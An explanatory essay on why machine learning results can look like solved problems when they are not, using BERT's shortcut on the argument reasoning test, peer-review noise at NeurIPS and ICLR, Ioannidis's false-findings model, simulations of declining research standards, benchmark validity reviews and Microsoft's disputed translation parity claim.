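# How publishing incentives and weak experiments lead AI researchers to believe problems are solved when they are not

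## What it takes for a research problem to be solved

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly measure progress by experiment. They pick a problem, such as reading handwriting or following an argument, build a system for it, and count how often the system gives the right answer on examples that weren't used to build it. When the system scores nearly as well as people, papers and news stories start to describe the problem as solved. Sometimes the problem isn't solved, even though nobody lied. Conferences and journals prefer results that show success (publication bias), and a flaw in an experiment can produce a high score even if the system can't do the task. Companies and public agencies may then adopt the system because of that score.

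### BERT and the argument test

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, provides an unusually clear example. The researchers who obtained its impressive score also investigated how it achieved that score, so every step is on record. Later language models are far more capable, and this example has no bearing on what they can do.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test. Each question gives a claim, a reason, and two candidates for the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects them. In one question, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim. Crowdworkers produced 1,970 such questions from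 reader comments on New York Times debates. They wrote the wrong warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to make the right one.

Guessing gets 50% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The 173 people who took the test online averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The best of 21 systems in a 2018 competition reached 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%, according to Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*.

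Then Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, about three points below the human average. (They labelled that average "untrained", though it covers all 173 participants, including those with training.) They did not trust the result, because answering the Google question takes some knowledge of search engines and monopolies that the task doesn't supply.

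BERT got some of its right answers from the word "not". In 64% of the questions, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker clues. So Niven and Kao retrained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, which left nothing to reason about. The best run still scored 71%. Restoring the reason added four points to the best run and restoring the claim added two, and they summed these to account for the whole 77%. That sum is only rough, because it compares just the best runs, and the median score fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason restored.

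Their last experiment is much stronger evidence. They added a second version of every question, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that "Google is a harmful monopoly" goes with the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. Across the doubled set, the words in a warrant no longer favour either answer. They trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the balanced ones. It averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. They wrote that results like their own headline score "are not meaningful and should be discarded".

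Rodrigues and colleagues later reran six of the competition systems and got roughly the scores their makers had reported, within 0.2 points for the winner. The same six scored between 47% and 56% on the balanced questions. The original scores were reproducible, but they were not evidence that any of these systems could follow an argument. The competition's organisers had noticed the negation cue and described a way to remove it, but they ran the contest without doing so.

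Even on the repaired, balanced test, a model could score near 80% without connecting a reason to a claim, which was the skill the test was meant to measure. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a refined successor to BERT, and it averaged 81.5%. When they deleted the reason from every question, a model still scored 78.5%. They suspected that shortcuts remained, but found no telltale words strong enough to explain the score. The claim and warrants may also give enough information on their own, since someone who sees only "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the two warrants can often guess which warrant belongs with it.

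### The parts of an experiment

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The researcher collects examples with known answers and divides them into three portions. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in the first portion, the training data. The researcher uses a smaller portion, the development set, to choose between versions of the program, and the third, the test set, only to measure performance. For the argument test, Habernal and colleagues divided the questions by date, with 1,210 from debates of 2011 to 2015 for training, 316 from 2016 for development and 444 from 2017 for the test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, regards this division as the one simple trick the field depends on.

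A metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Here it was accuracy, the share of right answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, often with a public ranking. A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. BERT had two obvious baselines, a coin flip at 50% and the competition winner at 71.2%.

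The random seed, which is easy to overlook, is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the program's starting values. Different seeds give different scores. With five of Niven and Kao's 20 seeds, BERT failed to train and scored close to chance. The median run scored 71.2%, the same as the competition winner, so a paper that reported only the best run would have claimed a six-point advance that a typical run did not show.

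What can a test score establish, then? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set this out formally. Take a system f and n test questions xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and let ℓ be the error on a single question, 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The test error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The researcher wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the questions that the same source could produce. The test error is a fair estimate of it under three conditions:

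1. The test questions are independent of the system, so nobody trained on them.
2. Each question is an independent draw from one unchanging source.
3. There are enough questions.

Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but they usually require a larger test set. With only 444 questions, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is wider than the gap between BERT and the human average.

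Even if all three conditions had held perfectly, BERT would have kept scoring in the seventies on new questions from the same crowdworkers, because those questions would have contained the same cues to the right answer. The conclusion that BERT could comprehend arguments would still have been wrong, despite sound statistics.

### Three claims that "solved" can make

In its narrowest sense, "solved" means a high score on one test. Researchers call MNIST solved in this sense. MNIST is a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits, and current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. The claim is reasonable as long as it is only about MNIST.

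A larger claim is that a system succeeds at the task the test stands for, such as reading handwriting or understanding arguments. The score alone cannot support this claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A is a set of further assumptions that someone has to defend separately, and I is the conclusion. For the argument test, A included the assumption that nobody could pick the right warrant without considering the argument. Psychologists who design intelligence tests have long worried about such assumptions. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

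The strongest claim is that a system works reliably in use, with whatever people, places and conditions turn up. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier had a low error rate on test images from the same source as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to cope with circumstances that change without warning.

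Researchers often use the same term for different claims. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "generalization" can mean doing well on the test set, on another population, or in the real world, and that confusing these meanings leads people to overrate current systems. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge of AI, but the term has come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. The researcher Benjamin Heinzerling suggests a partial remedy in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, his essay in The Gradient on the BERT case. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its handler's involuntary cues. Heinzerling suggests that while a dataset is new, researchers should claim performance on the dataset and not on the task, until they have tried giving models incomplete or scrambled questions and found no shortcuts.

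Benchmarks can still be useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the American defence research agency DARPA pushed the field towards shared tests in the late 1980s because, after decades of grand promises, it could not tell whether anyone was making progress. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the makers of a system that had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for predicting the shapes of proteins. That benchmark uses real proteins of the kind whose shapes biologists want to know, so doing well on the test is close to doing well on the actual problem.

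### How a paper gets published

Most machine learning research appears at conferences. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, a few researchers review it, and a more senior one (the area chair) weighs their reports and recommends acceptance or rejection. A journal may send a paper back for repeated revision, but conference review mostly happens in a single round, and Lipton and Steinhardt think this tilts decisions towards papers with strong numerical results. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper has no assurance that its authors will fix the flaw or that the next conference's reviewers will notice it, so accepting the paper can look like the best option.

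Reviewers also have little time. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) reports that submissions to CVPR, a large computer vision conference, rose from 2,123 in 2015 to 6,424 in 2020. With an average of five or six papers each, reviewers could not run the code even when authors supplied it, and corporate laboratories commonly supplied none.

Reviewers can see at a glance whether a method beats the previous best score, the "state of the art". Heinzerling wrote in The Gradient that reaching it on a common dataset "all but ensures paper acceptance", while a paper that offers a new dataset has to overcome a presumption of rejection. He called this anecdotal, but if he is right, researchers have more incentive to raise scores than to build the tests that give those scores meaning.

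### From a wrong result to a system in use

Publishing incentives can lead to harm in four steps. Publishing rewards positive claims, weak experiments fail to expose the false ones, corrections come slowly, and in the meantime other people put systems into use because they believe the claims. Two early critiques by working researchers together describe most of these steps.

Lipton and Steinhardt criticized papers for presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and using language loosely. They also criticized researchers who change many things at once without finding out which change helped. In one of their examples, a series of published gains in language modelling had come from better tuning of the training settings. Once researchers tuned every model equally well, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt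 suggested that the causes were complacency after real successes, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and attention from journalists and from investors, who sometimes fund a company on the basis of one paper. They labelled these causes as speculation, and offered examples but no measurements. They also granted that the field corrects itself, but only because people keep arguing about standards.

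Biderman and Scheirer followed the work from start to finish and found three points where illusory effects enter.

- During design, a team can build in a false assumption. Hundreds of papers claim to infer people's gender from things like handwriting or gait, though almost nobody thinks these determine gender.
- During data collection, the examples can contain material or patterns that nobody has checked. Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures, had more than 1,700 citations by the time outside researchers found slurs among its labels and its makers withdrew it.
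- During evaluation, researchers may report a single lucky run, or skip the comparison with a trivial method.

The argument test became flawed while its data was being created, when crowdworkers turned one warrant into another by adding "not". The competition's evaluation did not reveal this flaw.

Biderman and Scheirer's best evidence for slow correction comes from neural architecture search, the automated search for better network layouts. In 2019 Saining Xie and colleagues wired networks at random, and some of them matched the best results in the field, which suggested that the elaborate searches were adding little. By Biderman and Scheirer's count, 144 papers had cited this work, and more than three quarters of those mistakenly cited it as an example of architecture search being effective.

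The step from research to practical use is the least documented. Biderman and Scheirer mention commercial services that screen job candidates and software that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces, and they warn that exposing a flaw later does not undo the harm from systems already built on the research. They do not trace any single result through every step. BERT's 77% score never reached practical use because the researchers who obtained it discredited it in the same paper.

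Researchers can come to believe an unsolved problem is solved without anyone committing fraud, which means deceiving readers on purpose. Biderman and Scheirer illustrate the difference with random seeds. An honest experimenter might train a model once, happen to draw a good seed and report the score, while a dishonest one searches through seeds for a flattering result. Both can report the same number, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell which happened, though reporting scores across many seeds would expose the luck in either case. The best evidence that honest error is common comes from the critics' own work. Lipton and Steinhardt took several of their bad examples from their own papers. Biderman had withdrawn submissions after colleagues raised problems of this kind, and had told users that Biderman's own models were not fit for practical use.

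## Estimating how much selection lies behind a published result

A paper that reports a high score rarely describes every experiment that scored lower. Without a count of the missing experiments, readers can estimate the amount of selection from what everyone involved gains from a positive result and how well reviewers filter out results that were due to luck.

### What people gain by publishing

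Researchers need publications to get jobs. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat acceptance at a leading conference such as ICLR, one of the largest in machine learning, as evidence that a paper is good. Employers may rely on these acceptances even when their own staff distrust the papers. In *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more"), the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) reported one researcher's complaint that the top conferences publish too much exaggeration and fabrication, and added that laboratories like OpenAI still use those papers to decide whom to hire.

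Similar pressure exists in other sciences. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, mention that evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had 22 publications on average in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005.

A researcher whose idea fails usually has little to publish. The paper offers no new best score, and reviewers can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the researcher tuned the system badly. Refuting someone else's result also brings little reward. Researchers who try it have to pay for the experiments, end up without a new method, and may get drawn into a dispute. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* at one time refused to publish failed replications of studies it had published. In machine learning, *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) warns that criticism of standard practice may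 never reach the main venues.

Reviewers are unpaid, and many serve because they have to. For ICML 2026, authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and reviewers who neglected their duties risked having their own papers rejected (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). The best quarter of reviewers got free registration, but a reviewer who spends days checking one result still has less time to write papers. Many errors are also hard to spot by reading. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

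Conference organisers should care about reliability in the long run because it affects their reputation, but it is harder to show in the short run than size and selectivity. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 24,661 submissions, 6,552 accepted papers and 20,456 people attending in person.

### How much chance there is in acceptance

Of those ICML submissions, 23,918 went to the main track and the other 743 were position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results. Kim and colleagues report that the total was almost four times that of 2023 and that the conference accepted 26.6%. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). By early November 2026, 40,458 papers submitted to the next ICLR had public ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewers had spent 188 working years on them, assuming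 three hours per review.

NeurIPS organisers have twice tested whether different reviewers would pick the same papers. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 of these papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

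The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed about 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% under random choice. Greater selectivity would have made the committees' choices less consistent. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special prominence, and only three papers were on both lists.

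In a more recent simulation based on ICLR's first-round ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that if the 2027 conference reviewed its submissions again, it would accept only 47% of the papers it accepted the first time, compared with 56% for 2023. In the simulation, a paper in the top tenth, ranked by the average score many independent reviewers would give it, had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. These estimates leave out the later discussion between authors and reviewers, and most of the decline after 2026 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

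Chance in reviewing helps people who keep resubmitting, though it doesn't by itself favour false results over true ones. In the 2021 experiment, 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. If every rejected paper had that chance each time, more than half would be published within five more attempts. ICML's organisers have warned that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers and hope for luck.

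Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Review scores had no significant correlation with later citations among the 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. The researchers concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and they advised against judging individuals by their top conference papers. Citations measure influence, though, and neither NeurIPS experiment checked whether the papers' results were correct. Acceptance is therefore only weak evidence that a paper's main claim is true, although it is some evidence that the paper isn't among the worst.

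### What share of positive findings are true

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates, for medical research, how many published findings would be true if reviewers published every positive finding and nothing else.

Researchers in a field test many hypotheses, some true and some false. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for each false one. A test of a true hypothesis misses the effect with probability β, so its power, the probability that it detects the effect, is 1 − β. A test of a false hypothesis comes out positive with probability α, and most fields tolerate an α of 0.05.

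For each false hypothesis, then, the field produces α false positives on average. The R true hypotheses that go with it produce (1 − β)R true positives. The share of positive findings that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the true positives divided by all the positives:

PPV = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α] = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

If R = 0.1, power is 0.8 and α = 0.05, then 1,100 hypotheses would include 100 true ones and 1,000 false ones. The tests would give positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 50 of the false ones. Of the 130 positive findings, 80 would be true, so the PPV is about 0.62.

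Ioannidis then added bias. He defined u as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, because of how they designed the study, handled the data or chose what to present. This need not involve any dishonesty. With u = 0.3, researchers report 6 of the 20 true effects that their tests missed, and also 285 of the 950 false hypotheses that their tests had correctly failed to support. The field now has 86 true findings among 421, and the PPV falls to about 0.20. In general,

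PPV = [(1 − β)R + uβR] / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR).

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, suggested a simpler way to write the unbiased case. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α, which is 16 in this example, so odds of 0.1 become 1.6. With u = 0.3, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 2.6.

Competition between honest teams can make published findings as unreliable as bias does. If ten teams independently test each hypothesis, and one positive result is enough for a published finding, about 40% of the false hypotheses will get a positive result from at least one team. With the same R, power and α, Ioannidis's formula for several teams gives a PPV of about 0.20 even though u is zero. He also expected more false findings in fields where methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results,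 and he gave artificial intelligence as his example.

Ioannidis's title is more contentious than his algebra. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that his argument was partly circular, because his model let even good studies provide only modest evidence. They agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations work for any α, and that even without bias the PPV is probably below one half for most research other than large or randomized studies. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can measure R accurately.

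The model fits machine learning badly. Hullman and colleagues say the typical paper compares a new system with baselines on a set of benchmarks. It often has no significance test, so there is no α to put in the formula. A claim that one method beats another also isn't simply true or false, since the method may gain two points on one dataset and nothing on the next. Hullman and colleagues add that authors often imply that a result holds beyond their own data without saying where, which makes the claim nearly impossible to refute.

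Another problem is that machine learning teams often share a test set, so their errors aren't independent. All six competition systems that Rodrigues and colleagues reran on the argument test fell to about chance once the cues were removed. The formula also doesn't account for construct validity. BERT did score 77%, so anyone simply checking the reported effect would have counted that result as true.

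For these reasons, 0.62 and 0.20 are not estimates for machine learning. The formula is more useful for comparing claims. A surprising result deserves more doubt if dozens of teams were competing for the same record and each could adjust many settings before reporting a score.

### How standards can fall without bad intent

Ioannidis included bias in his model as an input. Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to find out how bias could arise among researchers who never cheat.

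1. Each of 100 laboratories starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort stands for careful methods, and at this level a laboratory's false positive rate is 0.05.
2. In each round a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, and one in ten of these is true. Careful work is slower: a laboratory with effort e starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e), which is about 63% at effort 75 and 100% at effort 1.
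3. Laboratories publish all of their positive results and none of their negative ones. Each new finding earns one point.
4. One of the older laboratories closes. The simulation then draws ten at random, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

Smaldino and McElreath ran this simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each. When they let power change and held effort fixed, the laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true. They considered this unrealistic because other researchers would notice. They next fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change, and this time effort fell and false findings increased.

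In the simulation, a laboratory's false positive rate is α = W / [1 + (1 − W)e], where W is power and e is effort, so at a given power, less effort produces more false positives. At effort 75, a laboratory publishes in about 8% of rounds, and 36% of its findings are false. At effort 1, its false positive rate is 0.67, it publishes in 68% of rounds, nearly nine times as often, and 88% of its findings are false. Careless laboratories become more common because they publish more and so have more successors, even though no laboratory chooses to become careless.

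Replication, meaning a fresh test of a published finding, did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, successful or not, and each earned the laboratory that ran it half a point. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points. When Smaldino and McElreath forced half of all studies to be replications, effort declined more slowly but eventually fell to its minimum. Some careless laboratories always escaped a failed replication, and those had the highest scores and the most successors.

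Other researchers have rebuilt the simulation. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, reproduced the decline. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, wrote new code from the published description, and Kohrt didn't look at the original program before finishing the first version. Most results matched, but one differed because of a bug in the original program, where laboratories always used the starting replication rate of 1%, whatever rate they had inherited. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 rounds, because a quick, careless replication was a sure way to get published. Once effort dropped far enough, new positive findings came so easily that laboratories abandoned replication again. Smaldino and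 McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledged the bug and noted that their conclusions still held.

Two later models extend this reasoning to peer review in AI. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026), an author divides effort between being right and looking right. If reviewers properly check a claim with probability q, the reward for looking right grows as q falls, and when checks are rare enough, the author does best by putting no effort into being right. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers adapt too. Low-effort papers increase their workload, and overloaded reviewers rely on superficial signs of quality, which makes low-effort papers more rewarding. Liu and colleagues describe their model as a warning mechanism, not a forecast for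 any conference.

These models show that rewards for output could degrade research, but only data can show whether they have. Most of Smaldino and McElreath's data comes from fields other than AI. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences and found an average power of 0.24 for small effects, with no improvement between 1960 and 2011.

### Evidence from machine learning

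*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure publication bias in machine learning. It covers published studies that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Systems normally get more accurate with more data, but among these studies, larger ones report lower accuracy. Saidi and colleagues tried to use this pattern to estimate the accuracy that the methods really achieve.

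They assumed that a team with n samples obtains an accuracy of

yₙ = A − a·n^(−b) + ζ/√n + εₙ.

Here A is the accuracy that the methods would approach with unlimited data, and a·n^(−b) is the shortfall from having limited data. The term ζ/√n is the average inflation from overfitting, which here means tuning a system to the quirks of its test data. The last term, εₙ, is luck, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. A team publishes only if yₙ exceeds a threshold, which is higher for small studies. Small studies therefore need more luck to be published, and luck also affects their results more.

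Saidi and colleagues estimated A with truncated regression, a technique for data in which every value below a cutoff is missing. If luck follows a bell curve, the average and spread of the visible part are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. They used the lowest published accuracies at each study size as a guide to the cutoff.

The method closely recovered the true learning curve in two tests. The first used numbers generated from the method's own equation. The second imitated research more realistically, with 20 simulated teams training classifiers on artificial data. Each team chose its input features by looking at the whole dataset, including the part it would later use for testing, and reported its accuracy only if it was high enough.

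Finally, they applied it to published studies and compared three of the estimates with later, larger studies that used brain scans.

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a larger study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the intervals, while the autism study falls well below. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism system still has room to improve. The gap could just as well mean that the corrected estimate is still too optimistic. Small studies might also report higher accuracy for reasons other than publication bias, such as recruiting similar patients from a single clinic, which makes the task easier. More fundamentally, the equation assumes publication bias from the start,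 without any count of unpublished studies.

Measuring selection directly would require a list of the experiments researchers began, including those they abandoned. ICLR's public reviews help a little because they cover rejected papers, but they don't cover work that nobody submitted. To show that incentives cause errors, someone would also have to change the rewards and see whether the error rate changed. The NeurIPS experiments used random assignment, so they can establish a cause, but they show only that the choice of reviewers often determines whether a paper is accepted.

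Overfitting can come from inexperience as easily as from ambition. Smaldino and McElreath thought that some researchers respond to rewards while others honestly misunderstand statistics, and that misunderstandings spread when they help careers. Better training would fix an ordinary misunderstanding, but it would have less effect on one that the job market rewards. There is reasonable evidence that some published scores are too high, but much less evidence about how far incentives are responsible.

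### The case that the field corrects itself

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that machine learning has an unusual advantage over other sciences, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". He attributes it to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in challenges with a public dataset, a fixed metric and a public ranking. When all of this is online, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

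Donoho argues that these practices explain the field's rapid progress better than any particular invention. Challenges had already taken face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor performance to human level before deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, became dominant. He thinks other methods would have improved in much the same way with the same investment. He considers the data and code the real product of research and describes the articles as "highly stereotyped press releases" for them.

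If he is right, Smaldino and McElreath's simulation may give too pessimistic a picture of machine learning. They allowed that replication could work if researchers replicated every published study several times, but dismissed this as implausible. It is more plausible in machine learning, where people who build on a method often run it again as a baseline. If the method doesn't work, they can drop it without anyone publishing a refutation. A challenge also fixes the data and the metric in advance, which removes some of the flexibility that Ioannidis worried about.

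Donoho supports his argument with history and examples but doesn't measure how many wrong claims survive. Rerunning an experiment can also be expensive. Huxiu cites a median estimate of about $8,900 per paper for the most highly rated papers at ICML 2026. Saidi and colleagues studied inflated accuracies in medical applications, where patient data is often hard to share.

Rerunning code also doesn't reveal a flawed test. The argument test that BERT seemed to pass had public data, a fixed metric and a competition, and its winning score was reproducible. Exposing the cues took a different kind of experiment, which the public data made easy but the competition didn't require.

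## Checking that the test measures the problem

Rerunning an experiment shows whether the score can be reproduced, but not what it measures. To find that out, a reader can write down the claim, the phenomenon it is about, the task that stands for the phenomenon, and the metric that scores the task. The reader can then ask of each part what else could have produced the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses these four parts to judge benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

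One of their examples is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems written out in words.

| Part | In GSM8K | What else could affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can reason | Skill at school maths that doesn't extend to other reasoning |
| Phenomenon | Mathematical reasoning in several steps | Reading comprehension, which the problems also require |
| Task | Short answers to word problems | Use of a calculator, or memory of similar problems |
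| Metric | Exact match with the correct answer | A correct answer reached by faulty steps |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, though they would have assessed reading separately and given every model the same help with arithmetic. Models did clearly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training. GSM8K scores are much weaker evidence of general logical reasoning than of grade-school maths.

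Researchers can test each rival explanation with an experiment. If reading ability might explain a score, they can test reading alone. If a model might not need part of the question, they can delete that part, as Niven and Kao did when they hid the claim and the reason from BERT.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that happens to predict the right answer in a dataset but isn't part of the problem. Suppose a researcher collects photographs of cows and camels, and 90% of the cows stand on grass while 90% of the camels stand on sand. A program that looks only at the ground will classify 90% of the animals correctly, and it will also score 90% on a test set drawn from the same collection. But it will misclassify every cow in a desert and every camel in a meadow.

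Training favours any pattern that reduces errors, whether or not it is the one the researcher had in mind, and the model often learns the easiest one. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), citing several earlier studies, describes image classifiers that rely on an object's background or texture and so give different answers for the same object in different surroundings. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem, which they call shortcut learning. They point to related problems in animal psychology and education, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems.

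Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the researcher claims. Using the ground is legitimate if the goal is only to sort that one collection of photographs, but it becomes a problem when the researcher says the program recognises cows. As with the argument test, a larger test set from the same source wouldn't expose the problem. The researcher needs photographs in which the ground doesn't predict the animal.

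### What experts found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts read and cut to 445, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon being tested, the task, the metric and the claims.

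Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which was common for ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.

Test makers often chose questions for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

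Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Above all, the percentages measure what researchers did and reported, not how many scores are misleading, because a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never explain why.

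The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Control for other skills, such as producing answers in a required format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, for instance by random sampling.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
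5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty and justify the number of questions.
7. Study the models' mistakes.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the phenomenon.

The seventh recommendation is especially useful to a sceptical reader. If most of a model's mistakes on a reasoning test are formatting errors, the test is partly measuring formatting. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but ask authors to explain any they skip.

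### Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). They tested it on sentences from a public set of 2,001 that the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had used in 2017. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

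The team checked their result carefully, repeating the evaluation with the same sentences and with different ones, and adding deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. They also published their data and warned that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

Their definition of parity was weak because it required only that raters' scores for the human and the machine show no statistically significant difference. A less sensitive test makes that result more likely. If raters can't distinguish a good translation from an excellent one, all competent translators will get similar scores. The result therefore supports parity only if these raters could have noticed a difference between the translations of these sentences.

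In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators to compare Microsoft's human and machine translations, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese text, while others saw only the English and judged fluency.

| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
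|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row shows no significant difference, which agrees with Microsoft's result even though these raters were professionals. The other three rows show a significant preference for the human translation. Raters who saw whole articles could notice errors that don't show in single sentences. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Microsoft had also asked only about accuracy, so its evaluation could have missed the difference in fluency that appears even in single sentences.

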